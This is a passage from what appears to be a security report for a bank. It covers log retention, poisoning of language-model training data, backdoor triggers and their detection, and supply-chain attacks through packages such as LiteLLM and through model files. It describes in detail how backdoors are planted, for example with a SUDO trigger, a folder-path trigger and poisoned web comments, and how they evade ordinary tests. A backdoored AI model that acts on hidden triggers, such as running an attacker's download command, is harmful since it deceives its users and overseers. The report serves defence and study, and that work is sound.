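But 30 days of logs may be too little to investigate a slow attack. In the Stony Brook experiment, bots tested the OpenAI keys, and someone spent the money about a month after the last image went up. By then, a 30-day log might have lost the test queries, which could have shown when the keys leaked. The simulated search that evaded Blacklight's similarity detector took almost three years. Linking the accounts in a distillation campaign can also require months of records.

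The bank can keep different parts of the log for different periods. It might delete conversation text after 30 days but keep the account, time, network address, model version, token count and filter results for a year. Those details would be enough to trace a stolen key or connect a group of accounts. They are still personal data, since they may show that somebody asked about missed payments every night for a month.

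Deleting text would break a tamper-evident chain if the signed records contained it, so the records can contain a hash of the text instead. A plain hash is risky for short texts, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values and a computer can try them all quickly. The software should therefore mix a long random number into each hash, store that number with the text, and delete the two together. The remaining hash still fits the chain, but nobody can use it to test guesses about the conversation.

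After 30 days, investigators would know that an account sent 400 queries in March but not what the queries said. They might be unable to tell an attempt to extract training data from a customer who uses the assistant heavily. If an alert comes in time, the bank can preserve the text for the accounts involved and delete the rest on schedule. If an attack causes no alert within 30 days, only the usage counts will remain. That is probably an acceptable loss for a chat assistant that hears about customers' debts and divorces. For the loan-scoring model, the bank would have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months once the Act's duties apply.

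## Poisoned training data

A usage log starts when a model goes into service. By then, a data poisoning attack may have been over for months.

The bank is exposed in two ways. Customers, suppliers and staff can all influence the payment records used to train its fraud model, and almost anyone can write the web pages that the supplier probably used to train the assistant's language model.

### The 250-document experiment

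*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested. The research team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have made the attack harder as models grew, because larger models learn from more text.

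They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient training, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Including repeat runs and some variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models.

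The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured the gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, while replies without the trigger stayed normal.

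The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Earlier experiments had assumed that attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of the training text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the team mixed them with 1,000 clean ones or 100,000. This casts doubt on an OWASP AI Exchange control that suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned samples. However, further clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

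Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. The team also did not test whether its backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### Harmful behaviour and later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The poisoned text taught the agents to download and run a program of the attacker's choice when their input contained a trigger. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was a company name in a folder path, which could already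 be on the victim's machine.

The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at a task produced the malicious command after all the later training.

| Model size | Folder path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. But this attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 2025 experiment. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 per cent of tasks. So 250 documents is not a threshold for every attack. The number needed probably depends on the behaviour, the trigger and how much clean training follows.

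An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comment sections on public websites. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the quality filters that developers use:

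0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. That is feasible with automated posting software, although websites may have protections that the simulation left out. Advertisements failed as a route because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

Graf and colleagues also planted a preference for one company over its competitor. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after later training. Larger models kept less of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The results may differ because later training contains many ordinary comparisons and recommendations, which can overwrite a general preference, but hardly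 any text with the attacker's trigger.

### Web addresses whose content changed

Researchers were concerned about poisoned web data before these experiments. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image collections that consist only of web addresses and captions. Maintainers publish such lists because storing the images would be expensive and could create privacy and copyright problems. Everyone who uses a list downloads the images separately, perhaps years later.

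The content at a web address can change after a dataset lists the address. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anybody can buy the name and serve different images from the old addresses. For $60, the group could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01 per cent of the roughly 400 million in LAION-400M. When the group replaced 1,000 images in its own copy as a test, a model misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials.

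The group bought several expired domains to count downloads and served no poisoned images from them. Over six months, it recorded more than 800 downloads of the ten collections that it could have poisoned. It found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

Carlini and colleagues asked the maintainers to publish a hash of every image, so download software could discard any image that had changed. Six of the ten collections did so, and the most popular download tool added an option to check the hashes. But three other large collections released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes.

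Wikipedia had a different weakness. Many developers train on its regular snapshots, which copied articles in a predictable order. Someone could change an article shortly before it was copied, and the change would stay in the snapshot even if a moderator reversed it minutes later. The group estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles, without accounting for Wikipedia's edit limits and bans. It recommended copying articles in random order or delaying the snapshot to include moderators' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50 to 90 per cent.

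### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody calculated the hash, but not that the file was clean at that time. If a poisoned comment is already on a page when the maintainer collects it, the hash covers the comment too, and every later check will pass. A signature on the dataset has the same limitation, though it also identifies who vouched for the data.

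A hash mismatch doesn't prove that an image was poisoned. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found that 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A strict check would discard the other 62 per cent, most of them probably harmless, since website owners often resize or re-encode their pictures. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design images that fool it.

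Hashes only help if the download script checks them. Two older face datasets already included hashes when the group began its study, but it found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset used them to verify the images.

### Four routes into the training data

A hash helps only if someone recorded it from the clean data before the poisoning, so its value depends on the route the poison took. The table shows how the route affects other controls that the bank, or any developer, might use.

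| Control | Public web page | Data supplier | User feedback | Intruder or insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control on the training data | No effect, because the attacker writes on someone else's site | No effect on poisoning at the supplier | Keeps out strangers but admits customers | Stops many intruders, but not staff with permission to edit |
| Log of data changes | Shows when the page arrived | Shows which delivery contained the data | Links each example to an account | Can reveal the change and who made it |
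| Hash check | Catches changes after the first collection | Catches changes in transit | No effect, because the original entry is poisoned | Catches changes to stored records |
| Separate training area | Holds data for checks | Holds data for checks | Holds data for checks | Reduces the number of people who can change the data |
| Data-quality tests | May catch unusual text | May catch unusual records | May catch coordinated entries | May catch altered labels |

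Data-quality tests are the only control in the table that might catch poisoned data from all four routes, but each of the other controls is more dependable on the routes it covers.

Suppose an administrator at the bank changes 300 labels from "fraud" to "legitimate" in a table of 40 million payments. A log of data changes would show 300 edits from one account, none of them linked to an investigator's decision. OWASP recommends monitoring for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours. A nightly hash check would also detect the edits, unless the administrator could replace the stored hashes. The bank therefore has to keep the log and the hashes where people who edit the data cannot change them.

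An investigator who misuses the normal correction process is harder to catch, because the software would treat the new labels as authorised and update the hashes. Requiring a second person to approve corrections would help but take more staff time.

Separating the training area from the places where staff collect and prepare data gives the bank a single point where it can test all incoming data. OWASP notes that checks inside the training area can also catch poisoning by a supplier or during preparation. However, separation alone does not detect poisoning, and a poisoned file that passes the tests will still enter the training area.

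The bank can ask a data supplier where the records came from, who labelled them and how they were processed. This provenance information helps the bank trace a problem and compare suppliers, but only if the suppliers answer honestly and completely. If two suppliers collected their data from the same poisoned website, using both would offer little protection.

### Limiting what users can teach the model

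Some systems keep learning from their users. OWASP gives the example of fake accounts that post positive reviews to make a shop recommend certain products more often. At the bank, a fraudster could make small, genuine payments with a particular reference text and never dispute them. The bank would label them legitimate, and the next version of the fraud model might learn to treat payments with that text as safe.

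Here throttling can limit an attack before it does damage, because the training data arrives through the live system. Suppose the attack needs 250 such payments and the bank uses at most five payments per account in each quarter's training set. The fraudster would need 50 accounts instead of one to poison a quarter's data, and each account would need its own identity check. The number 250 comes from language models, and a fraud model might need far more or far fewer examples. The cap applies only to training, so customers can still make as many payments as they like.

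The bank can also wait before training on new payments, much as delaying a Wikipedia snapshot gives moderators time to make corrections. After three months, cardholders will have reported many of the frauds that first looked legitimate, but the model will also learn about new kinds of fraud three months late. The bank could compromise by using confirmed frauds immediately and holding back only undisputed payments from new accounts.

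Logs let the bank undo some of the damage. If the training set records which account each example came from, the bank can remove all the examples from an account that turns out to be fraudulent and retrain the model. Without that record, it would have to guess which examples to delete or go back to an older dataset.

Graf and colleagues recommend that websites guard against poisoned comments by requiring a login, limiting how quickly people can post and flagging repetitive comments. Developers who collect web pages could also remove the comment sections or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. All of these measures make a planted comment less likely to enter a training set, but developers depend on thousands of website owners to carry out the first three.

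### Searching the data for poison

Data-quality tests look for examples that differ from the rest. The simplest tests check formats and permitted values, which catches careless tampering. Others use a model to find less obvious differences. In activation clustering, for instance, developers run the training examples through a model and group them by the internal activity they produce. Poisoned examples may form a small group of their own, because the model reacts to the trigger instead of the normal content. Developers can also train a model with and without a suspicious batch and reject the batch if it makes the results worse.

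The second method can easily miss a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves normal results almost unchanged. Attackers can also make poisoned examples resemble clean ones. The gibberish in the 2025 experiment would be fairly easy to filter out, but Hu and colleagues got their best results with ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the trigger and the command as if they were facts. For the largest model with the folder-path trigger, the success rate was 92.7 per cent with these documents and 3.2 per cent when the same information appeared as sample conversations, which are easier to recognise.

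Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the poison from gibberish and repetitive text but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. A good rewriting model keeps the meaning of a document, including any false claims.

A filter has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents, because a small number may be enough for an attack to work. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the collected data and a filter removes 90 per cent, 250 remain, which was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents, and to leave no more than that, the filter would have to remove at least 96 per cent. If the attacker planted 25,000 documents, it would have to remove at least 99.6 per cent.

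False positives do less harm here than at the query interface. Wrongly deleting one web page in 1,000 barely affects a language model, whereas wrongly blocking one customer in 1,000 leads to complaints. False positives matter more in the bank's fraud data. Real frauds are rare and often look unusual, so a strict filter might delete the examples most useful for training the fraud model.

OWASP also suggests splitting the data randomly, training a model on each part and treating disagreement between the models as a sign of poisoning. With five models, 250 poisoned documents would leave about 50 in each part, perhaps too few to work. But each model would be trained on only a fifth of the data and might be less accurate. An attacker with 1,250 documents could also poison all five models equally, and they would then give the same wrong answer.

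### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose the fraud model's trigger is a reference text that appears by chance in one payment in 50 million. A test set of 10,000 payments would have a 0.02 per cent chance of containing it. Even if it did, one wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and nobody would investigate.

Experiments with language models confirm that ordinary tests reveal little about poisoning. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that models with a backdoor for stealing data lost less than 1 per cent on a standard conversation test. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports differences close to zero on three common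 tests. On a fourth, which measures truthfulness, the changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. A change that large might prompt a closer look, but it isn't proof of a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning can also change scores.

Testers could add unusual inputs to the test set, but they would still have to guess the trigger. The folder-path trigger, for example, would be hard to guess because it looked like a normal part of a request and worked with paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

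### Scanning the trained model

Other methods examine the model itself for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It relies on three observations:

1. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Given only the markers that normally surround a chat message, they often reproduce parts of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
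2. A trigger changes how the model processes its input. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its reply becomes much more predictable.
3. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact text.

The scanner extracts memorised text, breaks it into fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88 per cent) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, so a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 20 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

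Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. Backdoors with varied effects, such as different kinds of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so the bank could run it on a model it had downloaded but not on the rented model behind its assistant. For that model, the bank would have to ask the supplier for evidence of a scan.

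Without the weights, a customer can only send prompts and study the replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds each reply back to the model as the next prompt, to see whether it eventually produces its own trigger. Averaged over six models, the method found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, with false alarms in 0.17 per cent of rounds on clean models. If every round were independent, 100 rounds would find a trigger 89 per cent of the time, but they would also cause a false alarm on about 16 per cent of clean models. Results varied widely between models, and the method found nothing in one of the six, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean.

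Two newer detectors have done better, but only on a few models so far. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a clear signal for all eight backdoored models it tested. One backdoor was triggered when people expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts about related subjects also stood out. A tester might therefore notice a problem around that subject without guessing the exact trigger.

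The other detector, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), analyses how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It had produced no false positives in earlier tests, but it wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings. A correction removed both errors, and the detector still found all 50 backdoored models in that test. A bank that fine-tunes its own models should therefore measure the detector's false positives on clean models trained the same way as its own.

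### Throttling and logs after deployment

Throttling queries to a deployed model can't prevent poisoning that has already happened. It also hardly limits the use of a backdoor, because the attacker already knows the trigger and may need only one query. With the folder-path trigger, the attacker doesn't have to send any queries, because the victim's own request can activate the backdoor.

Monitoring individual queries could still catch a trigger in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that compares each input's effect on the model with that of normal inputs. With a simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, the detector rated a randomly chosen triggered input more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one about 99 per cent of the time. It also did well with a complex trigger, for which two older methods were hardly better than guessing. But if only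 one query in a million contained a trigger, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered query.

Limits on an agent's actions work against both injected instructions and backdoors, even when no one has found the backdoor's trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, least privilege and human approval for risky commands.

Logs help after something has gone wrong. Suppose the bank discovers 40 fraudulent payments that its model scored as almost certainly safe. In the log, 38 of them have the same reference text, which appears in only one in 100,000 other payments. Investigators can add the text to test payments that the model normally blocks. If the fraud scores fall sharply, they have probably found the trigger.

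They can then search the training data for the same text and close variants, and use the log of data changes to find out how it got there. If the records came from 60 customer accounts, the bank can remove everything those accounts contributed and retrain. If an employee added them, the bank has to review that person's other changes as well. The bank can do all this only if it kept the reference texts in the log.

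## Malicious packages and model files in the development environment

A malicious software package or model file can run code on the machines where the bank builds its model, so it can do more than poisoned data, which affects only what the model learns. That code can copy payment records, steal passwords or change the model directly. It can do this without querying the finished model, so throttling and usage logs at the query interface won't stop or detect it.

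### Notebooks, packages and files that run code

Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, documents that combine text, results and short blocks of code. They repeatedly run a block, check the result and change the code, usually without anyone reviewing it, and a block can also install a new package. The blocks share one running program, which normally has the data scientist's permissions and may still hold a database password from an earlier block. If a block prints that password, the notebook saves it with the results, and anyone who receives the file can read the password.

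Installing a package can be enough to let malware run. Every time Python starts, it checks for files ending in .pth, which can contain code. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) describes a password stealer that ran this way even if no program used the package.

Model files are a less obvious danger because they look like data. Many models built with PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, use Python's Pickle format. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Loading such a file normally involves running code, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. A developer who loads a file from an untrusted source may therefore run malicious code.

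### Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call language models from many suppliers through one interface. Most developers install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's account of the October attack. The attack began on 27 May, when someone mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that the key had to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. The key still worked 136 days later, when the attacker used it to enter the tool and found an access token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The tool needed permission only to propose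 code changes, but the token had the full powers of the GitHub organisation's owner.

The table follows the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) and adds practices that could have stopped or revealed each step.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Practice that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Someone publishes the master key | Scanning files for secrets before publication, and revoking exposed keys at once |
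| 10 October | The attacker finds the owner's token | A token that can only propose changes |
| 10 October, 22:11 | Build jobs send two engineers' tokens to an outside address | Blocking unknown outgoing connections from build servers |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides code protections and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository | An alert when anyone overrides a protection |
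| 21 October, 11:39 | One stolen token starts the release and another approves it | Approval from a separate physical device |
| From 11:40 | Users install the malware | Pinned versions, or a waiting period for new releases |
| After installation | The malware steals credentials | Keeping credentials off the machine, and blocking unknown outgoing connections |

LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from an account locked to a device in its office. It had relaxed the rule that same week to release more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The strict rule might not have stopped the attacker, who could have used the owner's token to remove it. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the audit log. A token with narrower permissions would have protected LiteLLM better.

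A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malicious version less than half an hour after its release, but it was early morning on the US west coast and LiteLLM's staff learned of it almost an hour later. PyPI blocked the release at 13:23, about an hour and three quarters after it came out. By then it had been downloaded about 49,000 times, according to a count by the security company Wiz quoted in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. Narrow key permissions and spending caps limit the damage from such theft, even when the malware gets through.

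The March attack came through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers then appear to have bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. A scanner with access to a project's secrets can leak them like any other program, so the bank should pin and review its security tools too.

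Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* attributes the malware's discovery in March to luck. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

LiteLLM says the March versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and the package normally gets about 1,700 a minute across all versions.

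### Pinning packages and waiting for new ones

Pinning means installing an exact version of a package instead of the newest one. Unlike a plain list of version numbers, a lock file also records a hash of each package, so the installer rejects a file that has changed. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it pinned its packages. But a pin protects a team only until its next update, so someone still has to review the new version before changing the pin.

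PyPI also recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example by setting the installer to ignore anything published in the last three days. A three-day wait would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks and the first malicious version of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package that attackers compromised in December 2024. That version stayed available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that users discovered the compromise because the code on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub. Another user had noticed the processor running at full load.

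Waiting to install new releases delays urgent security fixes, although some update tools make an exception for them. It also works only if someone else finds the malware in time. Researchers can scan new releases right away, but malware that does nothing suspicious for a week could still get through.

Using fewer packages helps too. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's package for calling its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because its software calls Mistral's service without using that package (LiteLLM, 2026).

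If malware gets in, a list of permitted outgoing connections can keep it from sending anything out. The March malware sent stolen secrets to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A person skimming a network log might have missed it, but software that allows only listed addresses would have blocked the connection. A data scientist's machine needs to reach a package index, a model repository and a few internal systems, so the list can be short. Malware could still send data out through a permitted site, as the EchoLeak attack did with a Microsoft service.

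Projects that publish packages can replace stored access tokens with short-lived ones, which the package index issues to the build pipeline for each release. The second round of the Ultralytics attack used an old token that nobody had revoked. However, short-lived tokens do not help much against malware inside the pipeline. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) describes malware that stole secrets from build systems and requested new Azure and GitHub tokens. The malware ran from a start-up file in two releases of Microsoft's official package for building AI agents, which the attackers published in roughly half an hour, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

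### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Pinning would not help the bank if the first version it downloaded was already malicious. That is a particular concern with shared models, since anyone can upload one under a plausible name.

Digregorio and colleagues looked for such files on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository of models. They collected 88,789 model files from 40,162 projects last updated in 2025. They excluded files that needed additional software, then loaded the remaining 77,974 and recorded what each did to the computer. Their system flagged 23 files, and the group inspected each one and confirmed that it was malicious. Some ran operating system commands, and others opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine.

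This is about one file in 3,400. The true share could be higher, because the group didn't inspect the files that its system passed. It also tested only loading, so it would have missed an attack triggered by the model's first prediction. But a typical user's risk may be lower, since people mostly download well-known models.

Each practice would have acted at a different point in such an attack. Scanning might have caught the file before anyone opened it. A safer file format could have kept the code from running when the file was loaded. If the code had run in an isolated environment without passwords or real data, the attacker would have found little to steal. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the reverse shell from reaching its operator.

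Safer formats also have limits. A file that contains only weights isn't enough to rebuild the model, so the user has to get the model's structure, any custom layers and the code that prepares its inputs elsewhere, and each of these can be malicious. Even formats designed to be safe have had flaws. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a way to run code from a .keras file, the Keras library's format, even with the library's safe mode on. Hugging Face added a scanner rule for the flaw, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later.

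### How well model scanners work

Most scanners are static, meaning they examine a file without running it. They look for known attack patterns or compare the functions a file calls with an approved list. Other tools restrict what a file can do while it loads. Digregorio and colleagues compared several tools with their own system, RE-MOAT, on 334 Pickle-based models.

| Tool | Method | Harmless files wrongly flagged (of 275) | Malicious files missed (of 59) |
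|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches for known patterns | 35 (12.7%) | 5 (8.5%) |
| Fickling | Checks calls against an approved list | 117 (42.5%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Restricts loading | 117 (42.5%) | 0 |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading with rules for each model | 73 (26.5%) | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Watches for a few suspicious actions | 1 (0.4%) | 17 (28.8%) |
| RE-MOAT | Watches for any unexpected action | 0 | 0 |

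If ModelScan performed equally well on the 77,974 files from Hugging Face, it would catch about 21 of the 23 known malicious ones and wrongly flag about 9,900 others. With so many false alarms, a team would soon be tempted to switch the scanner off.

RE-MOAT relies on the fact that loading a model is a predictable task. It works in four steps:

1. The developers run about 1,600 harmless models and record their system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or connect to a network.
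2. An analyst checks each kind of action and adds the legitimate ones to a list. Each library has separate lists for loading a model and for making predictions.
3. The system runs an unknown model and records its actions during the same step.
4. It flags any action that is not on the list, such as reading a password file.

The lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries each. Adding a new library takes an experienced analyst one or two working days. On a laptop, the monitoring added at most a few seconds per model. Because the system doesn't look for a particular exploit, it also caught all 31 test attacks that the group built from published flaws, recent research and a flaw not yet public. Four of the attacks abused legitimate TensorFlow functions and acted only when the model made a prediction, so a scanner that monitors only model loading would have missed them.

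RE-MOAT's perfect score in the table depends partly on how the group defined "malicious". The group no longer counted as malicious 21 files that earlier researchers had given that label, 18 of which only ran a command to print a message or do something similar. Under the old labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files, or 26 per cent. Printing a message is harmless, but a cautious bank might still reject a model file containing such a command, because normal models don't need one.

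An attacker could also write code that detects the monitoring and does nothing malicious until the monitoring stops. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, although the group knew of no model files that did it. Like the other tools in the table, RE-MOAT looks for attacks on the computer, so it would not detect a backdoor in the weights that makes the fraud model approve certain payments.

The bank can combine these tools. It could first scan a downloaded model on an isolated machine with no network access, passwords or customer data. It would then load the model there and make a few predictions while recording system calls. If nothing suspicious happened, it would copy only the weights into a safer format and rebuild the model with code its own staff had reviewed, so the original file would never enter the training environment.

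### What signatures prove

Signing a model takes more than signing one large file. As the OWASP AI Exchange points out, a model may also need a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a vocabulary, configuration files and code for making predictions. A change to any of these can alter its behaviour. The producer and the user therefore go through these steps:

1. The producer lists every file that the model needs and calculates a hash of each.
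2. The producer signs the list with a private key.
3. The user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature against the producer's public key.
4. The user's software refuses to load the model if a hash differs or the signature comes from someone else.

As with a signed dataset, a valid signature shows origin and integrity, but not that the files are harmless. LiteLLM said that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid.

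Since then, LiteLLM has adopted keyless signing, in which a pipeline gets a temporary certificate for each release, leaving no stored key to steal. But an attacker who controls the pipeline can still use it to sign a malicious release, so the code protections and approval rules remain just as important.

A build attestation records how a package was built, including which workflow built it. This helped investigators with the Ultralytics attack. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first malicious versions had valid attestations from the project's normal workflow, so the malicious code had to be in the source code or have entered during the build. The attacker had tampered with stored files that the build reused. The later versions had no attestations because the attacker had uploaded them with the old token. An installer that required attestations would have rejected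 only the later versions.

### Bills of materials and release gates

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components, usually with version numbers and hashes. Bills of materials for machine learning, sometimes called ML-BOMs or AI-BOMs, can also list datasets and models. The inventory lists what the producer's tools recorded, so it can be incomplete, and a malicious component may appear in it under its normal name.

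Such an inventory is most useful when news of an attack arrives. In March, LiteLLM warned that another package could have automatically installed the malicious versions for people who had not requested them. It published scripts that search build records for the affected versions. A bank with 60 AI projects and an up-to-date inventory of each could instead find the affected projects with a single search.

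An inventory can't block anything by itself, so the bank also needs a release gate. This program checks the inventory before each release and stops the release if any component breaks a rule. Typical rules would reject a component known to be compromised, a package less than three days old or a model without a valid signature. The gate acts too late to protect a data scientist who installs a malicious package during development, so the package installer should apply the same rules.

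### Secure development for data scientists

NIST's *SP 800-218A* (2024) extends the agency's general guide to secure software development to generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. It adds integrity checks on training, testing and fine-tuning data before use, and recommends protecting model weights as well as code. The bank's fraud model is outside the publication's main scope, but the same practices would suit it.

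The OWASP AI Exchange advises companies to extend their existing code reviews, security tests and coding rules to data scientists rather than create a separate security process for AI. It recommends putting data scientists and software engineers in the same teams. One reason is that data scientists concentrate on getting a model to work, while software engineers have more practice writing code that others can test and maintain. The guide also suggests automated checks for mistakes typical of data work, such as creating a changed copy of a table and then forgetting to use it.

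The version records that link each model to its code, settings and data should also list the packages used in training. Suppose the bank discovers that a malicious package was on its training server for three hours. It can use these records to identify every model it trained during that time and rebuild each with clean packages, whereas it might otherwise have to distrust every later model. The records should also cover the test data, because RAND recommends checking both code and test data for tampering during evaluation.

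*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader scheme that assigns security tasks to eight roles, from business managers to a dedicated security engineer for machine learning. A small team would have to combine several of these roles. The descriptions of the security knowledge that data scientists and data engineers need seem to be swapped, and need correcting before anyone adopts the scheme. As written, data engineers are supposed to know how to train robust models, and data scientists how to manage data securely.

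The scheme includes threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone might attack a system before building it. Zhang and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist of six threats: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and gaining extra privileges. The bank's fraud team might ask whether a package on its notebook server could change payment labels (tampering) or send out payment records (information disclosure). It might also ask whether a downloaded model would run with the retraining pipeline's permissions. If so, the team could deal with the problem before anyone loaded the model.

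### How many teams follow the advice, and what it costs

The March attack gives a rough measure of how often people pin packages. The 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes average about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual 1,700. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the newest version. Many of these were probably automated, so the figure doesn't measure what share of companies pin their packages. But unpinned installation was common for a package that often handles valuable access keys. The OWASP AI Exchange also reports a low rate of automated testing in AI projects, which is consistent with this.

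Data scientists may reasonably object that these practices slow their experiments. Most experiments fail, so reviewing the code for each one would waste a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues accept that security involves trade-offs.

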